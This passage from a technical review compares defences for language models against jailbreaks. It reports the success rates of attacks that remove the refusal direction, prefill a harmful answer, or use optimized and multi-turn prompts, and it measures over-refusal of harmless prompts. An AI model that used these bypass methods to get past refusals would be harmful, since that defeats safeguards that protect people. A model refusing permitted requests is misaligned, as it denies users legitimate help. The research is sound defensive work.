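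The researchers compared this with refusal training that made refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that write the start of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after training with disturbances. For automatically optimized prompts, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The training with disturbances also altered the input embeddings, so these figures don't isolate the effect of disturbing the deeper layers.

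Helpfulness declined modestly. Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3, while refusal training alone left it at 63.9. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training. Results depended on the choice of data, layers and disturbance size.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove triggers that made five models answer harmfully. DPO alone had little effect when the trainer did not know the trigger, but DPO with LAT removed the behavior in all five. The trojan in the earlier experiments became stronger instead, which suggests that LAT works better when the trainer roughly knows what behavior to remove.

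### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a simple calculation. They found that four different attacks all shifted hidden states roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the direction to the strength it usually has for plain harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. They concluded that a trainer could imitate many attacks at once by removing this direction, without generating attack prompts.

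If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, removing it changes a state h to

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ · h measures how far the state extends along r̂. In the earlier example with two numbers, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), and the average states are (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The harmful average extends 7 units along r̂, so removal subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is also where the harmless average ends up.

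The model can refuse under these conditions only if the groups differ in some other way. If training moves the harmful average to (9, 2), its component along r̂ is still 7, but removing that component now leaves (4.8, −3.6), which is 5 units from the harmless average. The later layers can base a refusal on that difference.

The method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), has the loss

L = −p · log π(y | x; r̂ removed) − (1 − p) · log π(y | x) − log π(y′ | x′),

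averaged over the training data. Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and p is the probability of removing the direction. The last term trains the model to give a helpful answer y′ to a harmless request x′, with its states intact. Because the direction changes as the model learns, the trainer computes a new one for each layer every four steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs without any removal.

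Yu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 borderline prompts from XSTest. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B, except for the MMLU scores. Refusal training used the same data as ReFAT, and the LAT model was the one Sheshadri and colleagues released.

| Llama-3-8B | Attack success, optimized prompts | Attack success, requests rewritten by a model | Attack success, refusal direction removed | MMLU | XSTest prompts answered |
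|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 97.6 |

Training on more refusal examples alone gave almost no protection against these attacks, so ReFAT's improvement came from removing the refusal direction during training. The attack that removes this direction is the most favorable test for ReFAT because it closely matches the training, but ReFAT also helped against text-only attacks. Optimized prompts succeeded 16.6% of the time on Mistral-7B, down from 63.5%, and 11.6% on Gemma-7B, down from 61.4%. Mistral answered 88.4% of the XSTest prompts, down from 92.4%, but training on refusal examples alone caused the same drop. All these models had trained on other XSTest prompts, which probably made the test easier.

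ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for each update, compared with 11 of each for LAT. Yu and colleagues justify this shortcut by arguing that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible disturbance. They found that the direction from the last few layers reduced the model's preference for refusing more than almost any of 99 random disturbances did. This test is easy to pass, because random directions rarely have much to do with refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of two larger Qwen3 models unchanged. The disturbances LAT finds by search would be a better comparison.

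### Removing it at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a method called DeepRefusal that removes the refusal direction at random places in the network. It calculates one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, the state at each layer and token becomes

h′ = h − Q · M · (r̂ · h) r̂.

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token within that layer, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training removes the direction from a hidden state only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The model therefore has to refuse when the signal is missing from some layers but not others. This could teach it to find new signals, but a layer that keeps the direction could also learn to restore what an earlier layer lost.

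DeepRefusal also uses recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, with 20 to 25 harmful tokens before each refusal. The training data consisted of 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 borderline prompts. Training took about 45 minutes on one processor. Xie and colleagues tested each part of the method separately on Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

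| Training of Llama-3-8B | Refusal direction removed | Answer begun by the attacker | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples only | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 |
| With recovery examples | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| With random removal | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 |
| With both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Training on recovery examples protected the model once a harmful answer had begun, and randomly removing the refusal direction during training protected it when that direction was missing. Neither method helped much with the other problem. Optimized prompts still worked against models trained with only one method, but rarely against a model trained with both.

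Xie and colleagues report that attack success fell by about 95% overall across four models. However, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and removing Llama-2-7B's own refusal direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time.

More frequent removal made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Llama-3 refused 20.0% of 200 borderline prompts when the removal probability was 0, 28.5% when it was 0.5 and 49.5% when it was 1. But lower probabilities gave little protection. At 0.3, an attack that removed the refusal direction still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Llama-3's knowledge and arithmetic scores fell only slightly, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 6.89 to 5.94, while plain refusal training lowered it to 6.27.

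In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) also tried recalculating the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. An attack that removed the refusal direction from the resulting model succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they report that the recalculated directions were unstable. This conflicts with ReFAT's results, although the two methods differ in other ways. They left ReFAT itself out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

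### Whether refusal gains a second route

LAT does not necessarily spread refusal over more directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied the original version of LAT to Llama-2-7B-Chat and analyzed the differences between its hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with about 54% in the original model. When the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of requests and the original 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained with disturbed input embeddings refused 38.1%. The result was the opposite of what the researchers had expected, but the experiment covered only one model and one version of LAT.

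ReFAT and DeepRefusal explicitly target the refusal direction, but they remove only one direction at a time. This can leave other refusal signals in place, so the model may be able to refuse without learning a new one. For instance, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 77% of the time after removing one direction and 96% after removing five.

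In each of ten rounds, Coalson and Hong search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, then train the model to refuse while removing that direction and all earlier ones from every layer and token. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's, with no directions removed. Because earlier directions stay blocked, the model can't lower the loss by returning to them.

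They tested whether this produced backup signals by removing all ten directions together. This raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1% in their version of Llama-3-8B, but to 97% in a comparison model where each round had blocked only the latest direction. Both models had several directions that could cause refusals, but only theirs could refuse without them. Their model was less protected when the researchers searched the finished model for a new direction and removed it. That attack succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the original Llama-3.

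Coalson and Hong also retested LAT and DeepRefusal on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the models, with six kinds of attack and 50 XSTest prompts for each.

| Average over five models | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
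| Cumulative removal | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

All three methods made the models much safer, and the difference between cumulative removal and LAT was not statistically significant. The methods differed more in helpfulness. After LAT or DeepRefusal, the models refused about two in five harmless XSTest prompts, a problem that earlier tests of LAT had not detected. After cumulative removal, they refused about half as many, but its training data included other XSTest prompts. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal had a lower attack success rate than cumulative removal (0.7% against 1.9%), but the model answered only 38% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 100% after cumulative removal.

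Backup directions did not solve the problem of harmful openings. When an attacker wrote the start of the answer, the Llama-3 model trained with cumulative removal still complied at least 83.5% of the time. Its training had no recovery examples, and DeepRefusal had failed in the same way when trained without them. The other models did better, and three of them complied at most 5.5% of the time.

Another successor, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tries to make the disturbances more varied. It argues that LAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal each expose the model to too narrow a range of harmful behavior. Its method adds several disturbances at an early layer and measures the average shift that each causes at a later one. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is highest when they are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length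 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The model learns to refuse under all the disturbances, while a KL term preserves its answers to harmless prompts. The paper reports more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to attacks afterwards, without excessive refusals.

More varied refusal examples alone may provide some of the same benefit. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a case study of OLMo-2-1B, Labunets (2026) linked the weakness of the refusal direction to training data in which refusals keep starting the same way. Varied openings spread the changes in hidden states over more directions and made refusals harder to remove, even without disturbing hidden states during training. The result needs testing on larger models, but it suggests that refusal may depend on a single direction partly because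 the refusals in the training data are so alike.

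## Side-by-side comparisons with refusal fine-tuning

To decide whether a loss on hidden states is worth adding, researchers need to train the same model with and without it, then measure both safety and helpfulness. Such experiments are less common than tests of a new method against similar ones. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) observe in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that researchers almost always evaluate methods that work on internal states separately from methods that train on text.

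### Five methods on the same models

Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with SFT, DPO, gradient ascent, RR and their own method, X-Boundary, which is RR with an added loss for borderline prompts. They wanted to defend against multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and approaches the harmful request over several messages. SFT used 1,680 conversations in which the model refuses the harmful request. The other methods also used harmful answers.

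Each model was tested with three multi-turn attacks (ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo), four sets of harmless prompts (XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest), and tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming (HumanEval). The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B.

| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack success | Average success of three attacks | OR-Bench prompts refused | Average refused on four harmless sets | HumanEval |
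|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 39.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 59.2 |
| SFT | 19.5 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 54.3 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 62.2 |
| RR | 16.5 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 59.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 59.8 |

On this model, RR was about as safe as SFT. It refused more of the OR-Bench prompts and fewer of the other harmless prompts, so the two methods had similar over-refusal on average. RR preserved programming and arithmetic skills better than SFT. It was slightly safer than DPO but refused more harmless prompts. X-Boundary was as safe as RR with less than half the over-refusal, although it still refused 28.7% of PHTest prompts, twice as many as the original model.

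The ActorAttack column makes all the methods look better than they are, because that attack also generated the training conversations. RedQueen and Crescendo are fairer tests. Every Crescendo result is a multiple of 2%, which suggests only about 50 attempts, so small differences between methods mean little.

The next table gives the same averages for three other models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was a later addition, without gradient ascent.

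| | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless refused | Mistral-7B: attacks | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Qwen2.5-14B: attacks | Qwen2.5-14B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2 | 8.2 | 53.2 | 12.1 | 57.0 | 4.8 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 46.7 | 25.8 | 45.9 | 26.0 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 24.7 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 43.8 | 7.9 |
| RR | 11.0 | 31.1 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 12.0 | 47.8 |
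| X-Boundary | 13.7 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 7.8 |

RR was safer than SFT on these models, and on Qwen2.5-7B it also refused fewer harmless prompts on average. DPO consistently refused fewer harmless prompts than RR but blocked fewer attacks. X-Boundary was nearly as safe as RR on every model and refused far fewer harmless prompts.

Outside tests support the safety results. In *D-Judge* (2026), RR lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17.0%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), X-Boundary lowered the success rate of a different set of multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%.

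Another group also found over-refusal after RR. In *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B refused 11.9% of a sample of OR-Bench prompts before RR and 53.7% after it. With the paper's own hidden-state method, the model refused 10.1%. That method's retain loss used harmless rewrites of harmful requests that kept most of the original wording, so the benign training data was mostly borderline prompts.

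Their count of refusals included irrelevant answers, which could make a large difference for RR. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that 77% of answers to OR-Bench prompts were garbled for a version of Llama-3-8B with RR and 22.1% for a version of Mistral-7B. A comparison that counts only refusals could therefore make RR look more helpful than it is.

### How X-Boundary treats borderline prompts

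X-Boundary has three losses:

L_erase = ReLU( cos(h′, h) ),

L_retain = ‖b′ − b‖,

L_separate = ReLU( cos(r′, b) ).

As before, a prime marks a state from the trained copy of the model, and unprimed states come from the frozen copy. The first two losses are RR's, with h for a harmful answer and b for a harmless conversation. The harmless data include borderline prompts with helpful answers. The third loss, which is new, pushes r, the state of a refusal to a harmful request, toward a right angle with the state of a borderline prompt and its helpful answer.

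The third loss uses refusals to separate borderline prompts from harmful ones. Lu and colleagues reason that the other two losses will turn most harmful states into refusal states, because the first drives harmful states from their old positions and the second preserves the model's existing refusals. Moving refusal states away from borderline states should then move harmful states away from borderline states too. It should also make the model less likely to refuse a borderline prompt, because that prompt's state will no longer point the same way as a refusal state.

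Suppose the refusal state is (3, 4) and the state for the question about the harmful effects of meth, with its helpful answer, is (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is also the separation loss. If training turns the refusal state to (−3, 4), the similarity and the loss fall to 0. But the retain loss also covers refusals and penalizes this one for moving by 6, so the two losses conflict, and their weights determine the balance between them. For Llama, the weights on the erase and separation losses fell from 10 to 4 over 180 steps, while the weight on the retain loss rose from 0 to 6.

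X-Boundary differs from RR in both its loss and its data, so Lu and colleagues added the two changes one at a time. Adding borderline examples to RR's retain data lowered average over-refusal from 34.8% to 19.8% on Llama, from 31.1% to 19.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.6% to 28.2% on Mistral. Adding the separation loss then lowered it to 14.8%, 11.9% and 19.8%, respectively. The extra data produced roughly 60–75% of the total improvement. These examples came from the same source as OR-Bench, although the researchers filtered out the test prompts. The data alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 36.0% to 11.7%, which left little room for the new loss to reduce it further.

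The separation loss was more useful on the hand-written tests, XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts resembled the training examples less. Larger amounts of borderline data generally reduced over-refusal but made multi-turn attacks more successful. The separation loss apparently lets a developer use such data with less damage to safety. On Mistral, adding borderline examples alone raised the RedQueen attack's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation loss brought it down to 13.5%.

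Lu and colleagues also offer a theorem about how fast the model learns, not whether it becomes safer. It bounds how far, on average, the states in one random sample of m hidden states would have to move to match another random sample of the same size. If all the states lie in n clusters of radius at most Δ, the expected distance is below 48Δ for every m up to n/(2Δ)². The researchers interpret a small distance as a sign that learning will be fast, and expect X-Boundary to produce tight clusters. In their experiments, X-Boundary reached a chosen level of training loss 26% sooner on Llama and 18% sooner on Qwen.

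The theorem is false as printed. Suppose the states are split equally between two clusters of radius 0.001 that lie 1 apart. If m is 1, each sample is a single state, and half the time the two states come from different clusters. The expected distance is then about 0.5, but the theorem's upper bound is 0.048. The published proof first derives a bound of 24√(n/m), which is below 48Δ only when m is larger than n/(2Δ)², not smaller. The measured speeds and attack success rates don't depend on this proof.

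### Refusal training that reaches further into the answer

These comparisons used fairly basic forms of SFT and DPO. Earlier work with recovery examples had already shown that training on text alone can affect later parts of an answer, and researchers have since found other ways to do this.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept DPO's loss but changed the order of the training examples. They first measured how hard each example was for the model. The model answered the request, and a separate text encoder turned that answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into vectors. The difficulty score was

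m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer).

If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, m is 0.3 and the example is easy, because the model's answer already resembles the safe one. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, m is −0.5 and the example is hard. The method uses these vectors only to sort the data, so it has no loss on the model's hidden states.

The researchers divided the sorted examples into three stages. Within each stage, they began with the easiest examples and gradually added harder ones. The share available after t of T steps was about √(t/T), so half the examples were available after a quarter of the stage. At the end of a stage, the trained model became the new reference model for DPO. The trained and reference models were then identical again, so every example's loss returned to 0.69 and provided a strong training signal. Changing the reference also lets the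 model move further from the original, because DPO's constraint applies to each stage separately.

One comparison used versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had removed the ability to refuse. Compared with standard DPO on the same data, the staged version lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. When an attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3 and from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama.

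To see how far into an answer the effect reached, Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. From token 20 to token 100, the average drop was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. In natural logarithms, drops of these sizes make a token about 27 and 8,100 times less probable, respectively. This is good evidence that a loss on text can change predictions well beyond the opening words. A similar measurement on harmless answers would show how much of the drop is specific to harmful text.

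The models lost little general ability, scoring 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU than with standard DPO. They refused almost none of the XSTest prompts, but a model that starts with its refusals removed has an unusual advantage on that test. The ordinary chat models already refused nearly all the harmful requests in the tests, so the staged version had little to improve when the researchers started from those models. On Llama, for example, harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The researchers did not compare the method with RR or X-Boundary.

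The researchers found that data quality may affect DPO more than many comparisons allow for. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used dataset, 82.2% of the "chosen" answers were unsafe, because the label marks only the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, another popular dataset, 87.2% of the "rejected" answers were safe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. A comparison that trains DPO on the unfiltered pairs could make DPO look weaker than it is.

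Even so, DPO did well in Guan and colleagues' comparison, which used PKU-SafeRLHF and gave each method the same number of examples. Averaged over three models, one hand-written attack succeeded 41.1% of the time before any intervention and 2.7% after DPO. With the best of three methods that steer hidden states while the model runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. The models refused about the same share of XSTest prompts with DPO (27.7%) as with the best steering method (28.1%), up from 20.5% originally. Steering was competitive mainly when there were few high-quality training examples. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to RR or X-Boundary.

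Text-only training can also avoid much of the usual over-refusal. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and check it before replying. That model answered 95.0% of harmless prompts on average across several tests, while a DPO-based alternative resisted attacks well but rejected many harmless prompts.

### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* also uses no loss on hidden states. Its models write an assessment and a decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE, before they reply. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations labeled harmful or harmless. A model received a reward of 1 if its final decision was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. Without the requirement to reply, it could have received the reward on harmful conversations by writing REFUSE and stopping. In another version, an automated judge rewarded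 the reply, and the model could also redirect the user to something safe.

The researchers also trained models on the same conversations using several older methods, including SFT, DPO and X-Boundary. The table shows the average attack success rate across five collections of multi-turn attacks, and the share of prompts refused in XSTest and XSB, another set of harmless prompts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: XSTest refused | Llama-3.1-8B: XSB refused | Qwen3-8B: attacks | Qwen3-8B: XSTest refused | Qwen3-8B: XSB refused |
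|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 53.9 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT | 24.1 | 14.0 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 17.6 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 10.4 | 34.4 | 19.8 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| X-Boundary | 13.7 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 49.1 |
| ShallowDefend, rewarded for the decision | 9.6 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| ShallowDefend, rewarded by a judge | 7.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

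The two versions of ShallowDefend were the safest on average, but they also refused many harmless prompts. X-Boundary was the safest of the older methods on Llama but less safe than DPO on Qwen3. Its main advantage in Lu and colleagues' tests was low over-refusal, but here it refused about half the XSB prompts on both models, more than SFT or DPO. This may be because its training data came from different conversations, since the borderline examples had contributed so much to the original result.

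Attacks written by people were the hardest to stop. On Llama, they succeeded 48.0% of the time against X-Boundary, 44.9% against SFT, 41.5% against ShallowDefend trained on its own decisions, and 28.9% against the version trained with a judge. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the 3.1-point difference between SFT and X-Boundary could be due to chance.

Several experiments suggest that the decision word causes much of the improvement. When the researchers removed it from the format and retrained the model, safety fell on all five collections, and human-written attacks succeeded more often than they did against the original model. The researchers also tried replacing the decision just before the reply. Forcing REFUSE made even an untrained model reply safely, while forcing COMPLY made it much less safe. The trained models still refused most harmful requests after a forced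 COMPLY, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

This protection doesn't extend through the whole answer. When the researchers forced each model to write REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model resisted short openings but became less safe as they grew longer. With longer openings, the trained Qwen3 model did little better than the untrained one. ShallowDefend assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages, which is reasonable for a chat service that writes the rest of the conversation itself. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can write the start of its answer.

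### Why the rankings change

The two comparisons that include X-Boundary disagree partly because settings that work for one model can fail on another. On Qwen3-8B, X-Boundary's original settings barely changed the model's behavior. *ShallowDefend* traces this to the length of the model's hidden-state vectors, which averaged 182, compared with 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. X-Boundary's retain loss measures distance, while its other two losses measure only direction. If a harmless state turns by the same small angle in both models, the retain loss is about 18 times as large in Qwen3, enough to outweigh the other losses. The table above shows X-Boundary's result after *ShallowDefend* rescaled the retain loss.

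DPO had a similar problem on Qwen3. The settings used for Llama left the model almost unchanged, so the researchers had to raise the learning rate and train for eight rounds. Otherwise, they might have concluded that DPO doesn't work on Qwen3. Poorly suited settings could also explain weak results elsewhere. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times the one for DPO, which may partly explain why SFT damaged programming ability more. They also tuned the number of borderline examples for X-Boundary on each model, choosing between 50 and 500.

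The choice of judge can reverse a result. On one collection of attacks, the main judge in *ShallowDefend* rated 97.9% of X-Boundary's answers on Llama as safe, compared with 54.5% for the original model. Another judge, Qwen3Guard, rated only 36.8% of them as safe, compared with 65.3% for the original. Judges classify garbled answers differently, which may explain some of this disagreement. The two judges' ratings were much closer for the version of ShallowDefend trained on its own decisions, at 98.8% and 98.4%.

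Except for Guan and colleagues, the researchers in these comparisons were testing their own method and knew best how to tune it, which may have favored it. The models with training on hidden states had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chat models, so it is unclear whether the rankings would hold for larger models.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, only X-Boundary used borderline examples, which produced most of its improvement over RR. Ordinary refusal training can use such examples too, as Meta did for Llama 3. The most useful missing experiment would give every method, including SFT and DPO, the same borderline examples and tune each with equal effort. This would show how much of X-Boundary's advantage comes from its losses on hidden states.

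## Why harmless requests are refused

Borderline examples in the training data accounted for most of X-Boundary's reduction in over-refusal, and its new loss accounted for the rest. This fits the common explanation that borderline prompts produce hidden states close to those of harmful requests, so training that changes how a model treats one also affects the other. If this is right, training that shifts harmful states can make over-refusal worse, and separating the two groups should reduce it.

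### Where borderline prompts lie

Zhang and colleagues, who translated hidden states back into words, also trained probes on 100 everyday prompts and 100 malicious ones in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes separated the two groups well but classified 100 borderline prompts from OR-Bench much like the malicious ones. The result was the same with 1,000 prompts of each kind. Malicious prompts also had a higher cosine similarity to borderline prompts than to everyday ones. The researchers conclude that borderline prompts lie at the boundary between the benign and malicious groups and partly overlap with the malicious one.

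The model may still be able to tell borderline prompts from harmful ones despite the probe result. Everyday and harmful prompts differ in topic as well as intent, and a probe can rely on either. Suppose the model's internal state for each prompt has two numbers, the first for how sensitive the topic is and the second for intent. An everyday prompt has the state (0, 0), a harmful one (4, 1) and a borderline one (4, −1). A probe with its boundary halfway between the everyday and harmful states has weights of 4 and 1 and labels any prompt scoring above 8.5 as harmful. The borderline prompt scores 15, so the probe labels it harmful, even though its second number distinguishes it from the harmful prompt.

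Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found signs that information separating harmful prompts from borderline ones exists partway through the network. When they plotted the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat layer by layer, the two kinds of prompt were distinguishable at layer 13 and overlapped increasingly in later layers. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern after layer 14.

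The overlap in later layers may be a result of refusal rather than its cause. The last layers prepare the next word, and this model refuses about three-quarters of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. If the model is about to answer both a borderline prompt and a harmful one with "I cannot", its final states for the two should look alike, whatever led to the refusal. A better test is to change the states and see whether over-refusal changes.

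### Separating the groups before safety training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports an experiment in which researchers gave base models ordinary safety training, with 20,000 everyday examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful and borderline prompts rose together. The researchers then estimated how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions for another. This influence was high between harmful and borderline prompts throughout training, so each example of refusing a harmful request also taught the model to refuse borderline ones.

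Contrastive refinement adds a short stage before the safety training, using 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. A contrastive loss at a middle layer makes the model's internal states more similar for prompts of the same kind and less similar for prompts of different kinds, while the later layers stay frozen. The safety training itself is unchanged. The table gives percentages. CoCoNot is another set of harmless prompts.

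| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | CoCoNot answered | PHTest answered | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety training | 59 | 94 | 85 | 93 |
| With borderline examples added | 59 | 96 | 85 | 91 |
| With contrastive refinement | 85 | 99 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety training | 34 | 87 | 80 | 95 |
| With borderline examples added | 53 | 89 | 83 | 95 |
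| With contrastive refinement | 71 | 96 | 91 | 94 |

This is some of the best evidence that hidden states matter, because adding borderline prompts from XSTest to the ordinary training data helped much less. However, a few hundred prompts among more than 20,000 examples have little weight, whereas the contrastive stage trained only on borderline and harmful prompts. A fairer comparison would give the borderline prompts more weight in the ordinary training too.

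The extra stage lowered Llama-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 45% to 39%. An automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time.

### How training on harmful requests spreads refusal

Chen and colleagues studied the same influence through gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful requests resembled one another and lay mostly along a few directions. They were more similar to the gradient for refusing a borderline prompt than to the gradient for answering it.

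Let ḡ be the average gradient for the harmful examples, g_r the gradient for refusing a borderline prompt, and g_h the gradient for answering it helpfully. After a small training step of size η on the harmful examples, the log-probability of refusing the borderline prompt, minus that of answering it, changes by about

η · (g_r − g_h) · ḡ.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with ḡ = (1, 0), g_r = (0.8, 0.6) and g_h = (0.2, 0.9). The change is then 0.6η, so every step on harmful examples moves the model toward refusing the borderline prompt.

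Also training on helpful answers to borderline prompts should counteract this, but part of each update favors refusal. In the example, a step on the helpful answer raises its log-probability by 0.85η and that of the refusal by 0.70η, a net gain of 0.15η. The change in the first weight contributes only 0.04η to the answer's increase but 0.16η to the refusal's. Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, removes this change by projecting g_h onto the directions at right angles to the main refusal directions. This leaves (0, 0.9), which raises the answer's log-probability by 0.81η and the refusal's by 0.54η, a net gain of 0.27η. GOAL doesn't alter the updates from harmful examples, because the model can't learn to refuse without them, so those updates still push it toward refusing borderline prompts.

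GOAL also uses a contrastive loss on the final layer, with a target cosine similarity below 0.25 between harmful and borderline states and above 0.75 within each group. The researchers trained on 200 harmful, 200 everyday and 100 borderline examples. They took the ten main refusal directions from the harmful examples' gradients. The table gives percentages. Of its sets of harmless prompts, only OKTest and CoCoNot contributed no training examples.

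| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OR-Bench hard subset answered | OKTest answered | CoCoNot answered | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 99.8 |
| SFT on the same examples | 66.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 97.9 |
| With projection only | 72.0 | 94.0 | 88.9 | 98.1 |
| With contrastive loss only | 69.0 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 98.5 |
| GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 98.6 |

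Most of the improvement came from the data, with plain SFT accounting for about 40 of the 50 points gained on OR-Bench. The projection and the contrastive loss each added a little, and worked better together. They mattered more on Gemma-7B, where SFT lowered the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 62.3% to 58.1% and GOAL raised it to 70.1%. Chen and colleagues caution that these gradients may not be the only cause of over-refusal.

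### Going easier on harmful examples that look borderline

Chen and colleagues decided against giving harmful examples less weight, since this might make the model less safe. Zhang and colleagues do reduce the weight of some of them in their method, MOSR, which modifies RR. They average the states of 1,000 borderline prompts and compute the cosine similarity cᵢ between each harmful example and this average. The example's weight in RR's harmful loss is

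wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ / T),

where the sum covers the batch and T, the temperature, controls how much the weights differ. If two harmful examples have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 and T is 1, their weights are 0.35 and 0.65. Training then disturbs the states near borderline prompts less than the others.

MOSR also adds about ten tokens of a harmful answer before each refusal in RR's retain data, as in recovery examples. The researchers reason that a model should have more context before it refuses. The next table shows average percentages over several attacks and over three sets of harmless prompts.

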